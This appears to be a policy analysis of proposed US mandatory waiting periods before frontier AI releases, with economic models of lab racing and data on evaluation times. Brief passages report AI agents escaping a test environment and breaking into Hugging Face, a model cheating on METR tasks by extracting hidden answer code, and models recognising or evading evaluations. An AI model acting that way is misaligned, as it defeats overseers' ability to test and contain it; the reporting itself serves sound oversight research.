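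| AI Risk Management and Security Act, September | Release | Frontier models | Access before release | 45 days | The date, unless the new board could object |
| Anthropic draft bill, October | None before a court order | Frontier models | No clock | None | No wait to end; a judge may suspend the model |
| American AI Security Act, November | First release, and deployment after substantial changes | Covered foundation models | NSA gets access | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA's recommendations carried out, or a missed deadline |

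An example with two imaginary labs shows the differences. Both hand over their models on 1 March. Reviewers take five days to find that the first model is harmless. They find that the second gives serious help with making a biological weapon.

Under Warner's July bill, both labs could launch on 22 March. The first would have waited 16 days longer than the testers needed, and the second could release a dangerous model. Under his September bill, both would wait until 15 April, if the new board could not delay either of them further. No other proposal in the table would make both labs wait until the same date regardless of how long the review took or what it found.

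Under OpenAI's blueprint, the first lab could presumably launch on 6 March. The second could also launch once CAISI reported, but it would have to publish the finding and explain its response, which would be embarrassing and might stop it from launching. Under the American AI Security Act, the second lab could not launch until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. Both labs would get the same date only if the NSA finished neither review and the lapse clause took effect for both. That date would be 30 April if the NSA had used the extension.

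The schemes of Trump and Hassabis are voluntary, so neither lab would have to hand over its model, and the 30 days in each is a maximum. Neither scheme therefore sets a mandatory waiting period, though Hassabis proposes licensing as a later stage. Under Anthropic's draft, both labs could launch on 1 March unless an evaluator had already reported the second model and a judge had suspended it. Amodei proposes a fixed minimum wait before a lab uses a model to build the next one, but both labs could still launch on the first day.

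Even the two Warner bills do not set a fully uniform wait. The July bill does not tie the 21 days to one exact version of a model, and its cure period would let a lab launch early for a short time without paying a penalty. A drafter could fix both problems without changing the basic design. Choosing the length is harder, since 21 days is shorter than the maximum in every other proposal that gives a figure, and Warner himself had moved to 45 days by September.

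### Where the bills stood in December

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it will have to go through committee again. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill with less than two months left. In those last weeks, the main push on AI in Congress was to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

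Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and Cruz will lose the Commerce chairmanship because Republicans lost their majority. Cruz, like any senator, will still be able to block unanimous consent, so Warner will need floor time and an ordinary vote. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees.

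Trump could also veto a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone voted, and the Democrats are well short of both. His order of 2 June avoided compulsory review, and in September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, Scripps News reports. He might still accept a short domestic wait as part of a larger bargain, such as one that overrode state AI laws, but Republicans in Congress would have to argue for it. Crowell & Moring expects pressure for legislation on frontier models but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

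The main rival proposal without a fixed waiting period is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would require independent audits and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan was reworking the bill in November and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

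It is not yet clear who in the House would handle a waiting-period bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write bills. Gottheimer wants the new House to begin with national security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk, and has said that Congress won't be able to "boil the ocean on day one".

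## The argument that an equal wait removes the reason to skip tests

The main argument for a waiting period is that competition gives labs a reason to test less, and an equal wait would remove it. A lab that spends a month testing a finished model gives its rivals a month to launch first, so it may test less than it would without rivals. If the law made every lab wait a month anyway, testing during that month would not delay a lab's launch. The argument assumes that launching ahead of rivals benefits a lab, that testing before launch can let rivals launch first, and that a wait binding every lab lets them test without further delay. Economists have modelled all three assumptions, but there is little direct evidence about how labs decide how long to test.

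### Whether launching first pays

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several ways an early launch could help a lab. Users' prompts and corrections give the lab data for improving the model, and a better model attracts more users. Customers also get used to a product, and an assistant that has learned someone's preferences is hard to replace. A lab with a better model can also use it to build the next one faster. A waiting period that covered only public release would leave this last advantage intact, because the lab can use the model before launch. The paper also acknowledges that user data may matter less where rivals can get similar data, or where more data soon stops improving the model.

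The length of a lead is easier to measure. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index and tracks which model ranks first. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

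This figure is for individual models, and labs often replace their own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI held the lead for 194 days in a row, although no single model after GPT-4 lasted a hundred. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so seven weeks of progress is worth roughly two points. The uncertainty in the scores is often larger. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, at 161, with a range from 158 to 170. Many customers would probably not notice a two-point gap.

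Even such short leads can be worth racing for. A short lead reduces the total value of being on top, but it doesn't reduce the loss from each week of delay. Suppose a rival is due to launch a better model seven weeks after a lab's own model is ready. If the lab spends three weeks on tests, it leads for four weeks instead of seven. It could easily lose the whole lead, since seven weeks of tests would use it up. Three weeks of tests would take up nearly half of this lab's time on top, but only about 6 percent for a lab with a year's lead, as OpenAI had with GPT-4.

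How much this matters depends on whether customers stay after a better model appears. If they switch easily, the leader earns a few weeks of extra sales, but if they stay, those weeks could win it customers for years. Epoch AI leans towards easy switching. In a review of its 2025 findings, it noted that open models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, and suggested that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models or offering better services around them.

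Labs behave as though rank matters. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and took resources from planned products to respond. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Google released it. A lab that believes it must launch first will cut its tests whether or not it is right, so it hardly matters for this argument whether Altman overestimated what the lost lead was worth.

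Launching second can also be an advantage. Choi and colleagues point out that labs build their models in similar ways, so one lab's model probably shares some of another's flaws. A lab that waits can therefore learn about its own model's risks by watching a rival's launch. In their model, instead of racing, both firms sometimes launch later than would be best for them jointly.

A lab that adopted the 45-day wait in Warner's September bill on its own would lose nearly all of the median seven-week lead. If the law required every lab to wait 45 days, every launch would move back by the same amount, and the leader would keep its seven-week lead.

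### Whether testing costs a lab its place

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that labs which delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. This is plausible, but the report doesn't measure how much market share a lab loses for each week of testing. The public evidence is mostly press reports, changes to company policies and statements from people inside the labs.

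In the best-known case, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, when testers had previously had months. The report relied on unnamed sources, who blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Both accounts could be true, and shorter testing is not always worse. Software can run in an afternoon a set of tests that used to take a team several weeks, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for. A lab in a hurry would probably cut the slower search for those dangers first.

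*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, uses the growing number of stories about rushed tests as evidence that leading firms neglect catastrophic risks. But it also argues that fierce competition should lead firms to spend heavily on preventing many other kinds of accident. Safety of that sort is hard to separate from product quality. A coding assistant that deletes customers' files will lose customers, so its maker has a commercial reason to test for the problem. Customers are much less likely to notice whether a lab checked that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the harm from such a weapon would fall on people who had never bought the product. Competition is therefore most likely to cut the tests that matter most to the public.

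The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also said that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions make the clause narrower than a promise to match the least careful competitor. The clause covers safeguards, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any test short. A waiting period alone wouldn't stop a rival from triggering the clause, because the rival could still launch without safeguards once its wait ended.

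In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their launch, if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other labs carried on. His reasoning is close to the second premise, although a company that wants to keep going also has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. That autumn, however, Anthropic held back new frontier models without any law requiring it to.

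Many lab employees agree with Kaplan about acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 of them signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international system that could slow AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that no single lab can slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated.

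But OpenAI did once stop on its own. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A serious enough incident can therefore outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a while. A waiting period would apply before any such incident, when that fear is strongest.

### Economic models of one lab holding back

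*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down, which makes it less likely to reach AGI first. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

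The main result is that the risk of disaster rises as more firms enter the race, because each one puts a larger share of its resources into speed and AGI arrives sooner. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. UChicago Harris (2026), the school's summary of the paper, quotes Dziuda's explanation that the other firms are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit everyone, so each may as well try to win.

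The economists also consider a firm that can credibly promise to go slower and spend more on safety. Its competitors should then slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. But a lab can easily withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic's revision of its own policy shows, while a law is much harder to withdraw. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep ..."

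This supports the general idea of binding every lab, but the model does not describe a waiting period. Its firms divide resources over the whole race to AGI and don't choose how many days to spend testing a finished product. A wait would not itself move any money from speed to safety. The result also depends on the model's assumptions. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, adding competitors made the players less reckless (Polborn 2025). The danger in that model came from having at least two players, and the most reckless player alone determined which levels of activity could last. On that view, a waiting period that missed the most reckless lab, perhaps a foreign one, would do little good.

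Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one lab acting alone. If a single lab slows to the pace that would suit all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. How rivals react depends on how the market rewards the winner. Gan and the Chicago economists agree that restraint can spread from one lab to others, but Gan's analysis makes a stronger case for a rule that covers every lab.

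### An example with two labs

A small example with invented numbers shows how an equal wait is meant to work. Two labs finish comparable models on the same day, and each must decide whether to run its safety tests. The first lab to launch earns 10 and the second earns 4. If they launch together, each earns 7. Skipping the tests lowers a lab's earnings by 1, because an untested model is more likely to fail in public or lead to a lawsuit.

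With no rule, a lab that skips its tests launches earlier than one that runs them. If the rival tests, the lab earns 9 by skipping (10 minus 1) and 7 by testing. If the rival skips, the lab earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. Skipping is better either way, so both labs skip and each earns 6, when each would have earned 7 if both had tested.

If the law makes both labs wait at least as long as the tests take, they launch on the same day whether or not they test. Each lab then earns 7 if it tests and 6 if it skips, so testing is better whatever the other lab does.

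| What the lab earns | If the rival tests | If the rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, lab tests | 7 | 4 |
| No rule, lab skips | 9 | 6 |
| Equal wait, lab tests | 7 | 7 |
| Equal wait, lab skips | 6 | 6 |

Under the wait, the rival's choice no longer affects what the lab earns, so neither lab has to trust the other. This is the main advantage of a fixed wait over a voluntary pledge. Both labs also gain from the rule, which would help explain why some labs might support it.

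The example assumes that both labs finish at the same time, launch only once, do all their testing after the filing date and have no rivals exempt from the rule. It also assumes that any problem the tests find can be fixed before the wait ends. The most important assumption is how much a lab loses by skipping the tests. With these payoffs, a lab gains 3 by launching first instead of tying and loses 3 by launching second. If skipping lowered a lab's payoff by more than 3, both labs would test without any rule. If skipping saved money overall, because the tests were expensive and the lab expected to bear little of the harm, both would skip even during a compulsory wait. The wait changes what labs do only when the loss from skipping is above 0 and below 3.

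A lab probably already tests thoroughly for failures that would drive customers away. When a catastrophe would mostly harm others, the lab may lose almost nothing by skipping tests, or may even benefit, so a wait may be too weak to help. The argument for a waiting period is strongest between these cases, when a lab's managers want to run a test and would drop it only because of time pressure. Many people at the labs say they are in that position, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many important tests this affects.

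Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much rivalry adds to risk. It compares racing labs with labs that follow a common rule, and estimates how much of the difference in risk comes from the contest to be first and how much from each lab bearing only part of the harm it causes. The contest's share depends on which of the two Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Removing it second closes less, and the averages over both orders are 65 and 44 percent. These figures illustrate an assumed scenario and concern the speed of development, but they suggest that a rule that ended the contest could remove most of the extra risk, even if each lab still bore only part of the harm it caused.

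### How large the reward for being first has to be

Choi and colleagues model almost the same decision as the example, with payoffs that depend on risk. Two firms each choose whether to launch at once or to test first and launch in the next period. A firm earns money if its model is safe and pays compensation if it is unsafe, but the compensation covers only part of the harm to society. A firm that launches early with a model that proves safe keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. Choi and colleagues assume that launching untested loses money on average in the first period, so two firms that cooperated would both test, at least when the tests are good.

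When the tests are perfect, the outcome depends on the expected loss from launching untested and the expected gain from holding the larger market share later. If the gain is larger than the loss, each firm launches early whatever the other does, as in the example. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms test even without a rule. In between, each firm launches early only if it expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this case a race driven by "fear of missing out".

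Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that both models are unsafe, and that otherwise both are safe. A safe model earns 1 in each period and an unsafe one costs its maker 5. Launching untested then earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average. If a firm that launches first keeps 80 percent of the market afterwards, 30 points more than the half it would have had in a tie, its expected gain is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. That is more than the loss of 0.2, so both firms rush. If it keeps only 70 percent, the gain is 0.16, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 60 percent the gain falls to 0.08 and both firms test.

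A compulsory wait would therefore be most useful where early customers stay and would change nothing where they leave easily. That makes the uncertainty about the first premise more serious, because customers gained through the same seven-week lead could either stay or leave.

In the middle case, where the firms race only out of fear, the wait would just have to assure each firm that the other couldn't launch early. It would not need to change their payoffs much. A verifiable agreement between the labs might give the same assurance, though competitors who agree to delay their products could run into antitrust law.

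A wait can also do harm in this model if the tests are poor. Public use of an AI model reveals flaws that tests miss, and a firm that can withdraw an unsafe product limits the damage while it learns. Delaying every launch delays those lessons. This objection is reasonable for hosted models but much weaker for open-weight releases, which a lab can't recall. Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability at the right level and reducing first-mover advantages. Where governments can't do enough that way, they think direct regulation based on risk assessment may be justified, and they give the EU's AI Act as an example.

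### Uneven finishing dates and short waits

The argument also holds when labs finish on different days, as they usually do. Suppose lab A finishes its model three weeks before lab B, and proper tests take four weeks. With no rule, if A tests and B skips, B launches in week three and A in week four, so A loses its lead by testing. With a six-week wait, A launches in week six and B in week nine, whether or not either of them tests. A keeps its three-week lead and has time to run every test.

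An equal wait removes the reason to skip tests only if it lasts at least as long as the tests. If thorough tests take eight weeks, a lab that skips them today launches 56 days before a lab that runs them. That lead would shrink to 35 days under the 21-day wait in Warner's July bill and to 11 days under the 45-day wait in his September bill. A wait shorter than the tests therefore lets labs run some of them without delaying launch, but labs still have a reason to skip the rest. If OpenAI's tests now take days, a 21-day wait would easily cover them, but the wait is meant to bring back the slower tests that labs have supposedly dropped.

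The example of labs A and B also shows that an equal wait doesn't reduce the reward for developing a model quickly. Lab A finished first, so it still launches first. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. A common limit on the share of computing power each lab spends on making its models more capable does slow the race. In his scenario, that limit lengthens the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field from 18 months to 69.

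### When labs meet again and again

The labs in the example launch only once, whereas real labs launch several times a year and can respond to what their rivals did last time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

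If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms hold back without any government rule. In the middle range, either racing or restraint can be stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore too pessimistic a model of some situations, but it may be about right for the present one if the labs privately think a disaster is unlikely or would mostly hurt other people.

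In the middle range, a law could help the labs settle on restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If filings were secret, a compulsory wait would lengthen that hidden period. Rivals would see each other's models weeks later than they do today, and a lab that suspected a competitor of pulling ahead might train faster as a precaution. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the authority announce each filing, with some measure of what the model can do, on the day the wait begins.

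## Whether labs would use the wait for testing

If every lab must wait equally long, each can test its finished model without falling behind its rivals, but labs might not use the time for testing. They might also rush their work before the wait, because the first lab to finish that work would still launch first.

### The race to file

The wait starts on the filing date, the day a lab registers its model, so labs competing to launch first would compete to file first. Suppose the two labs from the earlier example each have a model that still needs three weeks of safety training, the stage that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The law makes every lab wait 45 days and forbids changes to a filed model. Each lab must decide whether to finish the training before filing or file at once without finishing it.

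The payoffs are the same as without a rule, except that the loss of 1 now comes from unfinished safety training instead of skipped tests. A lab earns 2 more by filing early than by finishing, whatever its rival does, so both labs file early and each earns 6. They have 45 days to test their models, but the models are less safe than if neither lab had hurried.

A ban on changing the model during the wait also gives a lab less reason to look for problems. A lab that finds a serious flaw on day 20 can launch the flawed model on day 45, or it can fix the model, file again and launch after its rival. Testing is of little use to managers who already expect to launch on day 45.

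Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, goes further and argues that a mandatory delay makes released models worse than they would be with no rule. Qi, at the University of Michigan, posted the paper in March 2026, before peer review, and calls it "preliminary and incomplete".

In Qi's model, two firms each start developing an AI model at the same time and choose when to release it. Quality, q, improves with development time t, quickly at first and then more slowly. The harm an AI model does to society falls as its quality rises. Each firm's profit is e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s, where v is the value customers put on an AI model of that quality and s is the firm's market share. The term e^(−rt) shrinks with a later release, at a rate set by r, because later money is worth less. The first firm to release takes more than half of the market, so each firm wants to release slightly before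 the other, and both release too early.

Qi illustrates this with a market in which the first firm takes 70 percent. In the example's units of time, the firms release at 0.38, while the best date for society is 2.64. Qi then adds a delay of 0.19, half of the firms' development time. A firm must stop development when it announces that its model is ready, and it may release the model once the delay is over. Qi concludes that the firms would announce at 0.19 in order to still release at 0.38. Customers would get the model on the same day, but with half as much development, its quality would fall from about 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale that ends at 1.

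This conclusion is doubtful. Qi asserts that firms would bring their announcements forward by the whole length of the delay, but does not derive this from the profit formula, which implies otherwise. A delay of length Δ multiplies every profit by e^(−rΔ), whether a firm goes first or second and whenever it announces, so the delay cancels out when a firm compares going first with going second. The firms would announce at 0.38, when they would have released without a rule, and release at 0.57. The model would be as good as it would have been without the rule, but released later. On this reading, the wait neither harms the product nor reduces the rush.

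Qi's result could still hold for a lab with a fixed launch date. A lab that wants to launch at a conference on 1 June would have to file by 17 April under a 45-day wait, and would lose those weeks of training.

The model also treats quality as a single number, so more development always makes a product safer there, whereas real training can add dangerous skills along with useful ones. Qi's firms know exactly how good their AI models are, so they have nothing to learn from tests. Qi acknowledges, however, that a delay could be worthwhile if it helped screen out bad models.

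For lawmakers, the most important assumption is that quality stays fixed after the announcement, as it does when a company submits a drug to the US Food and Drug Administration. This assumption fails if labs are allowed to repair a model during the wait. In that case, Qi says, the model comes out later by the length of the delay, and it is better because the firm has kept working on it.

In the two-lab example, a lab that filed early could use the first 21 of its 45 days to finish the safety training, which would leave 24 days for tests. A 30-day wait would leave nine days, and a 21-day wait would leave none. But if labs could change the model freely after filing, they could file an early checkpoint and launch a different, untested model. The rule would need to permit repairs, forbid further training for capability, and specify which changes restart the waiting period.

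Qi prefers a minimum quality standard that every model must meet before release. In Qi's two-firm model, a standard at the right level produces the best outcome for society because neither firm can gain by releasing early, and a standard somewhat below that level is still better than no rule. A standard requires a reliable way to measure safety. Qi notes that the EU has struggled to write technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay. Someone also has to decide whether each model has passed, which makes a minimum standard a form of licensing.

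### A bare wait and a wait with a test report

If the law only forbids launching, a lab could comply while spending the 45 days on marketing and moving its safety staff to the next model. The closest thing to evidence of what labs would do is the two-week preview of GPT-5.6, when CAISI ran further tests. But officials had asked OpenAI for that delay and wanted answers, and a lab waiting out a fixed period would not face that pressure.

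Labs also choose their outside testers. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern inside the British government. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other outside evaluators may have examined Mythos 5.1. A waiting period alone would have postponed the launch without giving the institute any right to test the model.

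Lawmakers could instead make labs run certain tests during the wait and publish a report on them. Suppose one lab runs no tests, and another finds that its model gives serious help with a biological weapon but wants to launch anyway. If the law requires only a wait, both launch on day 45, and the public learns nothing about either model. If the law also requires a report, the first lab is breaking the law and the second has to publish its finding. Customers, insurers and courts could then put pressure on the second lab, though it could still launch. To stop it, the law would have to make labs act on their results, as the American AI Security Act would. Labs would then launch on different dates depending on their test results, so the wait would no longer be the same for every lab.

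California lets a lab publish its transparency report on launch day, which leaves outsiders no time to check it before release. If the report were due two weeks before the end of a 45-day wait, experts could question it while the lab could still change its plans, but the lab would have only 31 days to finish its tests.

Control over what evaluators publish also matters. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could give evaluators the right to publish their findings with trade secrets removed.

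Regulators would also have to define an adequate test, which could take years. Khan notes in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no official federal standard for judging a lab's tests.

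A duty to publish test results can discourage labs from looking for dangers if they choose their own tests. A written finding of danger could help someone sue the lab later, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running a test that could produce one. A fixed list of required tests would limit this, though it would also encourage labs to run only those tests.

Anthropic's draft bill would require labs to test their models and be transparent about the findings, according to a report carried by CNA, but it has no waiting period. Under such a rule, the lab that tested fastest would still launch first, so competition would push labs towards quick tests. Combining a wait with a testing duty would reduce both skipped and rushed tests better than either would alone, at least for work done after filing.

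### How long outside evaluations take

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the most useful published list of testing times. It draws on labs' and evaluators' own reports and covers models released up to April 2026. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some errors may remain. The list also leaves out the many evaluations for which nobody published a duration.

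| Model | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
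| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

Every evaluation in the table would fit within a 30-day wait, and nearly all would fit within the 21 days in Warner's July bill. But these figures show how long the evaluators had, which may be much less than they needed. Apollo Research received its first Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. A fixed wait would have given Apollo more time, though nobody has said how much would have been enough.

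Outside testers had more time with some older models. miclchen infers that they had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, during which they saw several unfinished versions. This fits the Financial Times' account of shrinking test periods, but METR had three weeks with GPT-5, so the decline has not been steady.

The EU's Code of Practice considers an evaluation period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most large-scale risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, says that assessing a substantially novel system often takes at least that long. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days if there are no holidays, so the 21-day wait is a week too short. A 30-day wait leaves two days to repair whatever the evaluators find, and a 45-day wait leaves 17, which is enough for many repairs but not for a second full evaluation. A 90-day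 wait would give a lab time for a full evaluation, 34 days of repairs and a second full evaluation.

How much of the waiting period a lab needs for testing depends on when outsiders first see the model. METR published a day-by-day account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It got an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said that the second one was final. A day later it said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November. Practice on the early checkpoint probably helped METR work that fast. A waiting period would not stop labs from giving evaluators early versions before filing.

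Even so, the two weeks covered a narrow set of dangers. METR looked at whether further development of such models could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or let a model survive and copy itself outside human control. It did not assess whether the model could help with biological weapons, how persuasive it was, or whether its aims matched its developer's. METR's main measurement was how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours. If there are enough evaluators, they can study different dangers at the same time, and the wait need only be as long as the longest evaluation.

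Testers may have too few staff to make full use of a waiting period. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. Labs also tend to release models around the same time. Qi lists frontier releases by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 12 and 24 November 2025. If four labs filed within two weeks under a 45-day rule, the same few teams would have to examine four models at once, and each model might get only a fraction of the testing time the law seemed to provide.

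A longer wait may not help much with some questions. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It could repair some tasks during a longer wait, but it would also need harder tasks that models can't cheat on, and evaluators have to build those before a model arrives.

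METR also worries that a future model might seem better behaved because it has learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators cannot rule this out through ordinary testing before launch, because they would need deep access to a lab's internal systems. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older article from the Centre for Future Generations, predicted that advanced models would recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. METR has since seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in.

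The same article warns that some dangers appear only after launch. People found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. Others can connect a model to new tools or train it further, and further training could remove its safeguards for as little as $200. Evaluators can try some of these changes during a wait, but they cannot try everything that the public will.

### Later launches at the same pace

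A waiting period delays releases without restricting training. If each model has to wait a month, a lab that would have released models at months 0, 4 and 8 releases them at months 1, 5 and 9, and its customers always use models a month older than they otherwise would. Epoch AI measured progress of about 14 points a year on its capabilities index. At that pace, the best model available to the public would score a little over one point lower with a 30-day wait, and about three and a half points lower with a 90-day wait.

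The wait can therefore reduce haste between filing and launch, but it doesn't slow the rate at which labs make models more powerful, so it gives no extra time to study each new level of capability before the next one arrives.

The main exception is a lab that needs the revenue or user data from one model to build the next, and such a lab is more likely to be small than rich. The pattern could also change if the wait were longer than the gap between models. A lab that finished a model every two months under a 90-day rule would have two models waiting about half the time. It might drop some minor upgrades and file only the bigger ones. Evaluators would then have fewer models to examine, and the public would see larger jumps between releases.

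### What users lose

Users keep the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's improvements. If each new model saved an office worker ten more minutes a day than its predecessor (an invented figure), a 30-day wait, with about 21 working days, would mean a loss of three and a half hours per release. A 90-day wait would mean a loss of more than ten hours. The loss is small for one person, but it would affect a very large number of people at every release, whether or not the new model was dangerous.

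GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. In one case, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, though developers could connect their software to it from the first day.

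GovAI counted the delays but did not measure how much they harmed users. The comparison also overstates one harm of a universal wait. American firms could use Claude 3 Opus while some of their European competitors could not. If nobody had the model, no firm covered by the rule would be at a disadvantage to another, and the remaining harm would be the loss of the work a better model would have done.

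Security is harder to judge, because a new model can help people defend their software as well as attack it. Anthropic lets customers at every access level use Claude Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. That makes it useful to a small company checking its own code. During a 45-day wait, the company would have to keep searching with an older model, while attackers kept using whatever models they already had.

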